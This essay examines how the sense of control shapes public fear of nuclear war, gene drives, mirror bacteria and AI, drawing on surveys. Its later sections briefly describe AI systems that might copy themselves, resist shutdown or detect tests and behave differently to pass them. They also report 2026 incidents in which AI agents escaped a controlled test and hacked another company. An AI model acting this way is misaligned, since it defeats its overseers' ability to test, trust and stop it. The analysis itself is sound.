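The public may be right that it has little power over nuclear war, but officials and scholars may overestimate how much power leaders have. Benoît Pelopidas, who studies nuclear weapons policy, argues in *The unbearable lightness of luck* that overconfidence in the controllability of nuclear weapons is dangerous. He treats France as an acute example of this overconfidence and blames it partly on a failure to learn from past crises.

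The argument depends on why past crises did not end in nuclear war. Weiner (2023) describes a common belief that deterrence "fails safe" because leaders calm down, technical safeguards work and people choose not to launch. If that is right, each crisis that ended peacefully is evidence of control. Pelopidas argues that some ended peacefully through luck. In those cases, the lack of a nuclear war is weak evidence that anyone could have prevented one under slightly different conditions.

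During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the US Navy dropped depth charges near a Soviet submarine, B-59, to signal it to surface. According to Nautilus' *Why Hasn't the World Been Destroyed in a Nuclear War Yet*, two of the three senior officers thought they were under full attack and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at an American aircraft carrier. The third, Vasily Arkhipov, vetoed the launch.

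A frightened officer could not fire without the agreement of the others, so the safeguard arguably worked. But two of the three officers wanted to fire, and it would have failed if someone more easily persuaded had been in Arkhipov's place. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary during the crisis, later said that both sides had "lucked out".

Others give more credit to deterrence. Hatfield, in *Luck in war*, contrasts McNamara with Donald Rumsfeld, a later defense secretary, who attributed the West's success in the Cold War to resolve and courage. Nautilus questions whether luck alone can explain so many near misses and turns to game theory. The usual argument is that neither side gains by attacking first if the other could still destroy it in return. That gives leaders a strong reason to step back even when they are angry or badly informed, but it offers less protection against an officer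 who believes the war has already started.

Suppose there were ten equally dangerous crises. If each had a 50% chance of causing nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all ten would be 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. With a 5% chance each time, it would be about 60%, and with a 1% chance, about 90%. The peaceful record is therefore strong evidence that the risk per crisis was below 50%, but only weak evidence about whether it was 1% or 5%. A 5% risk would be alarming if crises kept happening.

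Technical studies are unlikely to settle the matter either. Hellman, who has argued for applying risk analysis to deterrence, notes that engineers can usually classify a reactor's cooling pump as working or failed. A crisis can vary in severity in countless ways, and nobody can rerun the Cuban Missile Crisis to see how often it ends in war. Beliefs about control over weapons therefore rest on much weaker evidence than beliefs about control over reactors.

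### How well each view fits the nuclear record

The evidence on nuclear power and weapons gives only limited support to the view that lack of control itself makes people worry. Stress persisted near Three Mile Island, which fits this view, but people worry little about nuclear war. They may be suppressing a fear too great to live with. Some therapists found deep anxiety about nuclear war in clinical interviews, but Fiske points out that the people they interviewed were not typical of the population. Without better evidence of hidden fear, the simpler explanation is that most people rarely think about a danger they can't affect.

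The view that control stands in for trust has more support, at least for reactors. Goldsteen, Schorr and Goldsteen (1989), in *Longitudinal study of appraisal at Three Mile Island*, tested a model in which distrust of the authorities makes people see more danger, which makes them think their health has suffered and causes distress. If that order is right, trust matters because people use it to judge the danger. Trusting a plant's operators partly means believing they can prevent an accident, so the model also fits the view that judging control is part of judging risk.

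That third view also helps explain why Fukushima reduced Japanese confidence but not British support for nuclear power, if British people thought their own reactors were safe from a similar disaster. It explains fear of nuclear war much less well, because most people who gave themselves roughly a one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear war still seldom worried about it.

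## Genetic engineering, gene drives and engineered organisms

Modified insects and microbes can reproduce after scientists release them, unlike radioactive material from a reactor accident, which can spread over a large area but decays. If the organisms prove harmful, there may soon be far more of them than were released, so the danger depends partly on whether anyone can still remove them.

Biologists can sometimes build limits into an organism before they release it. Researchers can therefore study the effect of control by asking people about two versions of the same technology, one that stops by itself and one that doesn't.

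### The recombinant DNA debate

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared they would create a bacterium that escaped and caused disease. In 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists to postpone the experiments that seemed most dangerous. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under containment rules. The US National Institutes of Health issued rules in 1976 that combined secure laboratories with weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside.

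Public alarm about genetic engineering grew, and in the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a moratorium on the riskier research at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents studied it.

Slovic and colleagues report that leading researchers soon regretted having mentioned the remote risks. They quote a 1978 account by Rosenberg, in which people first praised the scientists for acting responsibly, then the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity, and finally critics vilified the scientists who had started the process. Slovic and colleagues explain this with the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge an event more likely if they can easily imagine or remember it. Discussing an unlikely danger makes it easier to imagine, regardless of the evidence. On this account, scientists who had loudly insisted that the experiments were safe might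 have caused alarm too.

Other explanations are plausible. Scientists rarely stop their own work, so a resident of Cambridge could reasonably have taken the pause as evidence of real danger. Residents also had grounds for distrust, because many of the people setting the rules wanted to do the research. The local dispute was about a laboratory Harvard planned to build in the city, which some Harvard biologists publicly opposed.

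The residents' panel is also evidence against the simplest version of the claim. Its members discussed the dangers for months, then recommended letting the research go ahead with extra precautions. But unlike most newspaper readers, they heard detailed evidence from both sides.

Rosenberg's account is weak evidence that the scientists' caution itself raised public fear, because it doesn't compare fear before and after they spoke out. No one can know how people would have reacted if the scientists had kept quiet and a journalist had discovered their concerns. The episode is therefore a poor guide for AI companies deciding whether to warn the public about their products.

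### Modified food and interference with nature

Surveys about genetically modified food could show how much a sense of control matters compared with other concerns, but researchers have mostly studied other factors. *Climate solution or corporate co-optation* (Nawaz and Satterfield, 2022) reports that survey studies of gene editing in farming tend to test whether knowledge, familiarity, trust or perceived naturalness predicts people's views.

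SCIMEP (2019), a science communication research group at the University of Wisconsin, reports that 71% of American adults agreed that editing the genes of wildlife "messes with nature", while 12% disagreed. Sjöberg had earlier found that similar beliefs predicted the perceived risk of nuclear power. But people who object to interfering with nature don't always want to stop a technology.

In *Food for thought*, Jones and Brown (2023) asked a representative sample of American adults to choose among blueberries or among orange juices that differed in price and in how farmers had controlled pests. One method used a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads through a wild insect population. On average, people paid less for produce grown among such insects, but the reduction was smaller than for produce from genetically modified plants or produce grown with more insecticide. A modified crop stays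 largely where farmers plant it, so if people worried mainly about losing control of a modified organism, they should have disliked the insects more than the crops. They may have cared more about what they were eating.

The study also shows how having a choice can matter. Jones and Brown estimate that only 27% of blueberry consumers and 25% of orange juice consumers object to gene drives, but those who do object strongly. If gene-drive insects spread everywhere, these consumers could no longer buy produce grown without them. Consumers as a whole would then benefit only if the gene drive prevented a price rise of more than 30% for blueberries or about 15% for orange juice. If alternatives stayed on sale, consumers would benefit overall.

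Those objectors want to avoid gene drives, so this isn't evidence that having a choice makes the technology seem safer. It fits the Norwich survey, in which lack of choice was linked more strongly to whether people accepted genetic engineering than to how risky they thought it was.

### How a gene drive spreads

An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to about half of its offspring. A new gene carried by a few insects therefore usually stays rare unless it helps them survive or reproduce. A gene drive copies itself from one chromosome to the matching chromosome, so nearly all of the insect's offspring inherit it.

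In the simplest case, insects mate at random, the copying never fails and the drive does its carriers no harm. An insect in the next generation then lacks the drive only if it inherits a copy of the gene without the drive from both parents, so

share without the drive next generation = (share without the drive now)².

If 1% of a population carries the drive at first, the share without it falls from 99% to 98% after one generation, 73% after five and less than 1% after nine. By the time people notice a problem, the drive may be spreading much faster than it was at release. A real drive would spread less smoothly, because copying can fail and insects can evolve resistance.

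A "replacement" drive changes the insects, for example so that they can't transmit a disease, and leaves them in the environment. A "suppression" drive reduces their numbers, perhaps by preventing females from developing normally. Scientists can try to design either type to stay local or die out. Nobody had released a gene drive in the wild when *Comptes Rendus. Biologies* published *Risks associated with CRISPR homing gene drive* (2025).

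### Does it matter to people whether a drive can spread without limit?

The best-known test is a survey of 1,018 American adults that Michael Jones and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in 2019. The Wildlife Society reports that 85% of respondents had never heard of gene drives, so the researchers first explained the technique and its possible risks and benefits. Each person then rated eight uses against farm pests. The uses differed in whether the drive's spread was limited, whether the target species was native, and whether the drive would replace or suppress it.

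Limiting a gene drive's spread had the largest effect on public support, increasing it by 22 percentage points and reducing opposition by 19, according to NC State University's *Public Support for Gene Drives in Agriculture Tied to Limits*. Targeting a non-native species increased support by 12 points, while the choice between replacement and suppression changed it by only about two. *Gene Drives in Wisconsin Agriculture* (Jones and Mitchell, 2019) put support for self-limiting designs at 57–60%. By contrast, nearly half of respondents opposed drives that could spread without limit and eliminate a native species.

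Evans and Schairer (2024) got a very different result in *Scientism, trust, value alignment, views of nature, and U.S. public opinion*, which used a 2021 survey of 2,095 Americans. Everyone read about modified mosquitoes that would reduce malaria. Some, chosen at random, read that the process "cannot be stopped until complete", while others read that it would stop unless people regularly released more mosquitoes. Evans and Schairer also varied three other phrases at random. None of the changes significantly affected whether people thought the mosquitoes should be used.

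By a rough calculation, the experiment would probably have detected an effect a quarter the size of the one Jones and colleagues found. The table compares the two surveys' main results.

| Use of the technology | Comparison | Difference in support |
|---|---|---|
| Farm pests | Limited or unlimited spread | 22 points |
| Farm pests | Non-native or native target | 12 points |
| Farm pests | Replacement or suppression | About 2 points |
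| Malaria | Highest or lowest belief in science's authority | 37 points |
| Malaria | Highest or lowest trust in scientists | 28 points |
| Malaria | Aged 65 or 25 | 8 points |
| Malaria | Process stops by itself or cannot be stopped | Not significant |

The largest differences in the table come from comparing people at opposite ends of a scale, so they aren't directly comparable with the effects of changing a gene drive's design. They are also predictions for one respondent profile and don't show that trust causes support. To measure trust, respondents were asked whether scientists act in the public's interest, which is closer to trust in scientists' intentions than in their ability to keep mosquitoes under control.

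The surveys may disagree because Jones and colleagues showed people several versions of the technology, while Evans and Schairer gave each person only one description. Someone who rates a limited drive and then an unlimited one can easily see how they differ, and may assume that the researchers consider the difference important.

Their wording may also have hidden an effect. "Until complete" suggests that the process has a safe end, while a process that needs new mosquitoes to continue might fail to control malaria, so a respondent could like the limit but dislike the weaker protection. Some respondents read both that the process could not be stopped and that the mosquitoes "do not reproduce themselves", which makes the mosquitoes sound fairly easy to stop.

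The benefits probably mattered too. Malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, and 75% of respondents supported using the mosquitoes. Americans also had little reason to expect such a release near their homes. The two surveys suggest that people prefer a drive with limits when they can compare designs, but that a single sentence saying the drive can't be stopped may not change their first reaction.

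Even the result from Jones and colleagues doesn't show that lack of control itself causes worry. They measured support rather than worry, and a drive that stays local can also do less damage. To separate the effect of control from that of expected damage, researchers could describe two drives that would cover the same area and have the same expected harm, and say that a public body could halt only one of them.

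### Worry without opposition

Evans and Schairer's respondents were often worried about a technology they supported. 53% were worried about the mosquitoes' effect on the environment, as were 37% of those who strongly agreed with using them. Measuring only worry would have made the public look much more opposed to the mosquitoes than it was.

Forty percent also agreed that modifying mosquitoes gives humans "too much power over nature", while 31% disagreed. This objection is almost the reverse of a complaint about lacking control, because someone can think that scientists will control the mosquitoes perfectly well and still object to their having that power. People who agreed that humans should rule over nature were more likely to approve of the modified mosquitoes.

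Support varies between countries, although differences in wording and purpose make comparisons unreliable. *Public opinion of gene drive pest control* reports that 32% of 8,199 people in New Zealand supported gene drives for conservation, and that worldviews explained their attitudes better than scientific knowledge. *Public attitudes to genetic technology for invasive pest control* found 59% support in an Australian sample.

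*Underlying beliefs linked to public opinion about gene drive and pest-specific toxin* (MacDonald, Edwards and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 1,200 New Zealanders about eradicating rats, which included beliefs about control. The main contributors to support for a gene drive were whether people thought it was good or safe and what people around them thought. Worries about unknown consequences and about going against nature also mattered. Beliefs about control were not among the key contributors. But in the theory used in the study, control means something close to personal control, so the result is little evidence of whether respondents thought anyone could stop a drive.

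### Reversing a release

Limiting how far a gene drive can spread does not make it reversible. A local drive could still do permanent damage within its area, and some people might accept a drive that spreads widely if scientists could reliably remove it.

Some evidence suggests that reversibility matters to scientists. *Perceptions and recommendations by scientists for a potential release*, a study of scientists in Nigeria, found that most participants were sceptical about genetically modified mosquitoes, but that most encouraged their use provided there was evidence of measures to remove them if a hazard appeared. The release was hypothetical, and people asked for recommendations may find it easier to name a condition than to refuse outright.

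That condition would be hard to meet for a gene drive. According to *The Promise and Challenge of Genetic Biocontrol Approaches for Malaria Elimination*, heavy use of insecticide might halt a small, isolated release. Scientists are also developing genetic methods to replace, alter or break down a drive, but have not tested any of them adequately in living animals. People alarmed by the release of one modified mosquito may also not want another released to correct it. The review concludes that the best protection for now is a thorough risk assessment before any release.

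### The warnings about mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in left- and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, but all known life builds its DNA and proteins from the same set. A mirror bacterium, which nobody can make yet, would use the opposite set. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued against creating one in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They estimated that the ability to do so was at least a decade away. They feared that immune systems and natural predators would often fail to control such bacteria, which could then spread widely and cause deadly infections in many species.

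Much of Adamala and colleagues' argument concerns whether mirror bacteria could be technically controlled. Even high-security laboratories have accidents. Scientists could make the bacteria depend on nutrients that do not exist in nature, but evolution or human error could defeat this safeguard, and it would not protect against someone who chose not to use it. Treatments might protect some people or places, but nobody could apply them across whole ecosystems. They therefore recommend preventing the creation of any mirror bacteria, including those with built-in safeguards.

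Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, explain why a low accident rate doesn't reassure them. Suppose 20 laboratories each have a 0.1% chance of an escape per year. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 45%. Health officials can usually manage a rare escape of an ordinary pathogen, but the same accident rate might be unacceptable for mirror bacteria if a single escape could be permanent.

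Some scientists once thought that mirror life would be unusually easy to contain. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes how the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis promoted it in their book *Regenesis* as a separate system that would not affect other life. Church later co-wrote the warning about mirror life with 37 others. By then, its isolation seemed dangerous, because it could also protect mirror bacteria from whatever normally keeps bacteria in check.

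Most of the 38 experts say they were initially sceptical that mirror bacteria could pose major risks. Their change of mind is some of the clearest evidence that experts consider control when they judge danger, although they also changed their minds because they came to expect more severe infections.

The warning quickly gained support. Two of its authors wrote in Think Global Health that, after a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers had signed a statement opposing the creation of mirror life unless future research showed convincingly that it would not pose severe risks. According to *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards*, Germany's biological safety commission endorsed the recommendations that September. Researchers also held meetings in Paris and Manchester, and *Mirror life at the crossroads*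 describes discussions in Japan about regulation.

*The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* notes that most discussion of these organisms has been about their dangers, and argues that they also offer exciting opportunities. It describes their behaviour in laboratories and clinics as uncertain. Adamala and colleagues see uncertainty as a reason not to build an organism that people might be unable to remove.

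The scientists who warned about mirror life publicised a hypothetical danger, something recombinant DNA researchers had reportedly regretted doing. Repeated public surveys on mirror life could therefore test whether expert caution raises fear, especially if some participants read the warning and others read a neutral description of the research.

### Organisms, reactors and AI systems

The three technologies present different problems for anyone trying to stop them.

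| | Nuclear reactor | Gene drive or engineered microbe | Advanced AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it make more of itself? | No | Yes | Possibly, by copying its software |
| Can it change after release? | It can deteriorate, but does not adapt | Yes, by evolving | Possibly, by learning or altering its own code |
| Can it plan to avoid a shutdown? | No | No | Possibly |

The best chance to control a gene drive or a mirror bacterium may come before release, while the organism is still in a laboratory or before anyone has built it. A missile in flight may also be beyond recall, but unlike these organisms, it can't reproduce. Operators who lose control of a reactor can later regain it, and engineers can use what they learn to make other reactors safer.

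AI could resemble biotechnology in this respect if a system spread copies of itself to many computers. But the copies would need working computers and electricity, which people can in principle cut off, whereas a microbe might live on nutrients in soil or water. The greater difficulty with AI is that a capable system might anticipate attempts to stop it, while organisms that evolve to escape a safeguard do so without planning.

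Scientists can study a gene drive in caged mosquitoes, which can't recognise a test and change their behaviour to pass it. An advanced AI system might do both, so a successful shutdown test would be weaker evidence that people could stop it after release.

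## What surveys show about the public, AI and control

Most Americans feel they have little control over whether AI plays a part in their lives. When Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults in June 2025 how much control they had, 57% answered "not too much" or "none", 30% said they had some, and 13% said they had a great deal or quite a bit. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) also reports that 61% wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, up from 55% in 2024.

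These answers are weak evidence of how people view catastrophic risk. People's sense of control over AI in their own lives can differ from their view of humanity's control over it. Someone may resent the AI in their search engine and still believe that engineers could shut down any dangerous system, while someone who never uses AI may expect it to kill everyone. Most polls ask about only one of these kinds of control.

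### Control over AI in one's own life

Pew's first question, about whether AI plays a part in people's lives, mostly concerns voluntary exposure. The second, about how AI is used, is closer to personal control. Neither is about anyone's ability to stop a dangerous system.

The same share of respondents, 57%, rated AI's risks to society as high or very high, but they may not be the same people. To find out whether people who feel powerless see more risk, researchers would have to compare their risk ratings with those of people who feel they have control.

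Between 2024 and 2025, the share who wanted more control rose by six points, but the share who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life went from 51% to 50%. This crude comparison suggests that the desire for control can grow without a general increase in concern. Much of the growth may have come from people who had been unsure, because the share who weren't sure fell from 26% to 21%, while the share who were comfortable with their level of control fell only from 19% to 17%.

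People who choose to use AI don't seem much calmer about it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 48% of daily users were worried about AI in August 2026, compared with half of all Americans. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them.

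That resembles the finding by Nordgren and colleagues that choosing a risk makes it seem greater, but anticipated regret is an unlikely explanation here. Using a chatbot does very little to bring about human extinction, so users have little to blame themselves for. Dislike of AI doesn't appear to explain the pattern either, since Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) reports that the most frequent users have highly positive opinions of it. The explanation may be that frequent users are younger or read more about AI.

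People also worry less about AI's effects on themselves than about its effects on society. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, a website about psychology and decision-making, surveyed 403 people in the United States. Travis M.'s *Study Report* found that 55% of them were highly concerned about AI's effects on society and 35% about its effects on their own lives. 43% were more concerned about society than about themselves, and 2.4% were the reverse.

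A simpler explanation for this gap than personal control is that society includes people who are more exposed to AI's effects than the respondent. A retired teacher, for example, can worry about what AI will do to schools and jobs without expecting to lose anything personally. A sense of control could also produce the gap, since it mainly lowers people's estimates of their own risk, but this explanation doesn't fit very well because most Americans say they have little control over AI in their lives.

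### Humanity's control over AI

In an October poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation, about eight in ten American adults said it was extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

This doesn't mean that eight in ten expect to lose control, since people can insist on safeguards even when they feel safe. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

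When people have to choose between worries about AI, though, fewer tend to pick loss of control. In July 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* reported that voters leaned towards AI disrupting the economy as a greater worry than AI falling out of human control. Two months later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* reported that 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so.

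Respondents who chose the economy or misuse may still care about control, even if they worry less about the machines themselves escaping it. The Foundation for American Innovation post argues that workers connect economic change with the question of who is in charge. A truck driver who fears losing work to self-driving lorries may well call the economy the bigger worry, yet also feel that the companies building the lorries have taken control of the driver's future. Stopping criminals or governments from misusing AI also requires institutional control.

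Results are similar when people answer in their own words instead of choosing between options. Kennedy and colleagues asked people who rated AI's risks as high to explain their main reason. The most common reason, at 27%, was that AI would erode human skills and relationships, followed by its effects on accurate information at 18%. People's ability to control AI came third, at 17% of this group, or roughly one in ten of all adults. One respondent wrote that society would be too slow to regulate AI. The category doesn't distinguish this worry about institutions from the worry that AI might be technically impossible to control.

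In the more detailed Clearer Thinking study, participants rated 16 concerns from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). On average, the top three were misinformation, scams and authoritarian governments using AI to control people. "Ceding of more and more control to AIs" came seventh, and superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses humans and gains the power to shape civilisation, came thirteenth.

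The exact ranks have limited meaning because many neighbouring concerns were too close to separate statistically, and people were on average at least "somewhat concerned" about everything except the suffering of AIs. But the top three concerns scored clearly higher than the bottom twelve, which included ceding control and superintelligence.

Several of the other concerns also involve control. Authoritarian use of AI ranked third, concentration of power fifth and autonomous weapons sixth. The first two are concerns about some people having too much control over others, so keeping AI under human control would not help and might make things worse. Many Americans seem at least as worried about other people using AI to control them as about humanity losing control of AI.

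### Jobs and the growth of concern

Pew's surveys suggest another reason to doubt that loss of control has driven recent changes in concern. In June 2026, Pew surveyed 3,488 adults, and 52% were more concerned than excited about AI. That share was the same as in 2023, but there were large changes among age groups. The table uses figures from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

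| Age | Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs, 2024 | 2026 | More concerned than excited, 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% | 39% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% | 47% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% | 56% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% | 59% | 59% |

Concern grew more in age groups whose expectations of job losses rose more. Among adults under 30, expectations of job losses rose by 12 points and concern by 16. Among people aged 50 to 64, expectations rose by only three points and concern fell by nine.

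With only four groups, this pattern could be chance, and changes in group averages may not hold for individuals. Pew's question is also a poor measure of worry about catastrophe. It is about AI "in daily life" and whether people are more concerned or excited, so someone who is very excited about AI but also very afraid of extinction might say they feel both equally. Still, the pattern fits the preference for economic worries in the Foundation for American Innovation's post.

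### One general worry about AI

People in the Clearer Thinking study who had one of the 16 concerns about AI usually had the others too. The average correlation between pairs of concerns was 0.48, and a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in people's answers. People who worry about AI taking control will therefore tend to worry about AI in general, but so will people who worry about AI copying artists' work. This makes the link between worry about control and general worry weak evidence that control is the reason people worry about AI.

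The study's factor describes how people differ in their concern about a single technology, whereas Slovic's dread and unknown factors in *Perception of risk* describe how hazards differ from one another. To place AI on Slovic's map, researchers would need people to rate it alongside other hazards on the psychometric characteristics, including personal control. Pew's control questions can't do this because they cover only AI, and the Clearer Thinking ratings measure concern about ceding control, not how much control people think they have.

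A person can think AI will take over many decisions and not mind, but someone who rates "ceding control" as a 4 is already saying that the loss of control worries them. That answer will almost inevitably correlate positively with another measure of worry, even if beliefs about control have no effect on worry.

### Trust in governments and companies

Beliefs about institutions are a better place to look for differences between people. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026. In it, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024, and 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same as in 2024.

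The government question comes close to measuring institutional control. The company question is more ambiguous, because responsible behaviour doesn't guarantee control.

The small overall changes conceal much larger ones within each party. In the table, each party includes independents who lean towards it.

| Share with little or no confidence in | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government regulation, Democrats | 54% | 74% |
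| Government regulation, Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| Companies' responsibility, Democrats | 59% | 65% |
| Companies' responsibility, Republicans | 60% | 53% |

Between the two surveys, Democrats lost confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI while Republicans gained some, probably in large part because the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. This creates a rough natural experiment, since AI systems became more capable for both groups. If worry depends on trust in institutional control, it should have risen more among Democrats.

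YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals worried about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, from 45% to 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in a September poll that 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

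I find this the most interesting evidence in the polls for a link between institutional control and worry about catastrophe, but it has weaknesses. Liberals are not the same group as Democrats, and the surveys cover different periods. Republicans' confidence rose by nine points, while conservatives' concern barely fell. Advances in AI may have raised everyone's concern, and greater confidence may have offset the increase among conservatives, but their concern might equally have stayed the same for unrelated reasons.

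Partisan feeling could also have produced both changes. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump has opposed slowing AI development, and that 67% of adults disapprove of his performance on AI. A Democrat who dislikes the president may distrust his regulators and come to see AI as part of his programme, without inferring either view from the other. The Clearer Thinking study found no link in October 2025 between political views and overall concern about AI, so the split may be recent or limited to some questions.

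In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the people running AI companies, and 86% supported requiring those companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Many people who doubt that the government can regulate AI effectively must therefore still want somebody to set rules.

Some of the distrust may show up as anger instead of worry. Rutgers reports that the share of Americans who say they are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. This could be a sign of growing outrage, in Sandman's sense of the term, and that outrage may be more about jobs or fairness than about whether anyone could shut an AI down.

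### AI compared with nuclear war and other catastrophes

In the 2023 poll that compared users and non-users of AI, YouGov also asked how likely nine possible causes were to wipe out humanity. The shares who thought each one at least somewhat likely included:

- nuclear weapons, 70%
- world war, 67%
- an act of God, 62%
- AI, 44%
- a global inability to have children, 36%
- an alien invasion, 25%

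AI ranked seventh out of nine risks. Lack of personal control can't explain why nuclear weapons scored so much higher than aliens, because people have almost no control over either. The same is true of the difference between asteroids and climate change in the survey by Pauer and colleagues.

YouGov found that the order changed somewhat when people rated their concern instead of the likelihood, so likelihood alone doesn't explain how concerned people are. Lack of control might explain part of the difference, as might how painful people imagine each ending would be or how often they see it in the news.

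Nuclear war remained a common choice two years later. In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 adult citizens to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Nuclear war was chosen by 55%, climate change by 34% and a pandemic by 26%. These percentages aren't comparable with those from 2023, when people rated each cause separately and so could identify more than three.

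AI's low ranking in 2023 may also be out of date. ChatGPT had been available for only a few months, and many people had little experience of AI that could do more than answer questions. A new poll with the same nine causes would show whether AI has overtaken any of the older dangers.

### Believing that the world will end

People's views about AI may also depend on how they think the world will end. DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) describes research by the social psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues. After six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada, they ran a preregistered study of 1,409 people from various religious backgrounds. Participants considered economic, environmental, geopolitical and societal risks, as well as technological ones such as AI.

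About one in three Americans expected the world to end in their lifetime. They saw global risks as more severe than other Americans did, feared them more and were more willing to make sacrifices to stop them. This fits the idea that people fear what they think is dangerous.

Billet and colleagues measured personal control by asking whether participants felt they had any control over the events leading to the end of the world. DW describes its effect only in combination with another belief. People who thought they had a part to play and also expected a utopia afterwards could better tolerate threats that distressed others. The expectation of a utopia might be enough to explain this tolerance, because someone who looks forward to what follows an apocalypse has less to fear from it, whether or not their own actions matter.

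People who thought the end of the world was in God's hands, by contrast, were less willing to make sacrifices to prevent global risks. They somewhat resemble the fatalists in Fiske's review, who reported little worry about nuclear war. But they may have been worried, since a believer might fear an event and still think it useless or wrong to resist.

### Did worry rise after the 2026 incidents?

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, initially without either company knowing. Psychometric researchers would expect such an event to cause alarm out of proportion to the damage, because people could take it as a sign that worse might follow. Travis M. had suggested that real events might raise concern even though giving participants fuller descriptions of AI's dangers had not.

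General attitudes moved very little. The table compares polls from before and after the September coverage of the incidents.

| Question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36%, August | 39%, September |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55%, March | 53%, September |
| AI is advancing or developing too fast (Pew, then AP-NORC) | 63%, February | 64%, October |

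Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) describes 39% as the highest level since the question was first asked in March. But chance alone could easily produce a three-point difference if August had about as many respondents as September, which had 1,277. August is also an uncertain baseline because some people may already have heard about the incidents.

The Quinnipiac figures are the easiest to interpret, since the pollster and question stayed the same and the earlier poll came in March, and they show no increase since then. Most of the recent change had already happened by that point. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the share expecting more harm than good had risen by 11 points in the year to March. The comparison between Pew and AP-NORC is weaker. Pew recorded 16% as not sure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC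 poll gave an opinion, so we can learn very little from the small difference between 63% and 64%.

All three questions are about AI in general, so worry about catastrophe could have risen without changing the answers much. Polls on extinction do show high concern. By the end of September, 73% of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) had asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 46% gave one of the two most concerned answers.

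Much of the 27-point gap may come from the wording. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" survival, a much weaker claim than that AI will end the human race. The YouGov figures for liberals and conservatives are better evidence of a long-term increase, though they don't show whether it happened before or after the incidents.

Even a clear rise in September would have been hard to attribute to the agents. Leaders of AI companies were calling for slower development at the time, and 69% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed news about this. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned over AI's possible threat to humanity, and data centres had become an issue in the coming midterm elections. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* linked its polling to a week of warnings about AI.

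The incidents may have had little effect because people already distrusted AI companies and expected them to lose control of their systems. Others may not have heard about the incidents, or may have thought they were a problem for computer security experts. Americans can't dismiss OpenAI's agents as foreign, as they may have dismissed the Chernobyl reactor, but a hacked company is much less serious than a catastrophe, and many people may not have connected the two.

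## Experiments that make AI seem more or less controllable

Nobody knows how Americans would have felt about AI in September 2026 if OpenAI's agents had stayed inside their test. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to learn about a controllable or an uncontrollable AI, but the uncontrollable AI usually sounds different in other ways too.

### Machines that act on their own

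Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, showed people in the United States a video of robots performing various tasks. In one version the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, while in the other they could only follow commands. Participants then rated how much robots in general threatened human jobs, resources and safety, which the researchers called "realistic" threats, and how much they threatened human identity and distinctiveness.

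People who saw the autonomous robots rated both kinds of threat higher. They also had more negative attitudes towards robots and were more opposed to robotics research. Both kinds of threat statistically explained part of this opposition, and realistic threats were often more important. This suggests that people opposed the research partly because they expected robots to do harm. However, the experiment didn't vary perceived threat separately, so some people may have disliked the robots first and then rated them as threatening. Realistic threats also include both safety and jobs, and someone who fears unemployment may not fear a robot attack.

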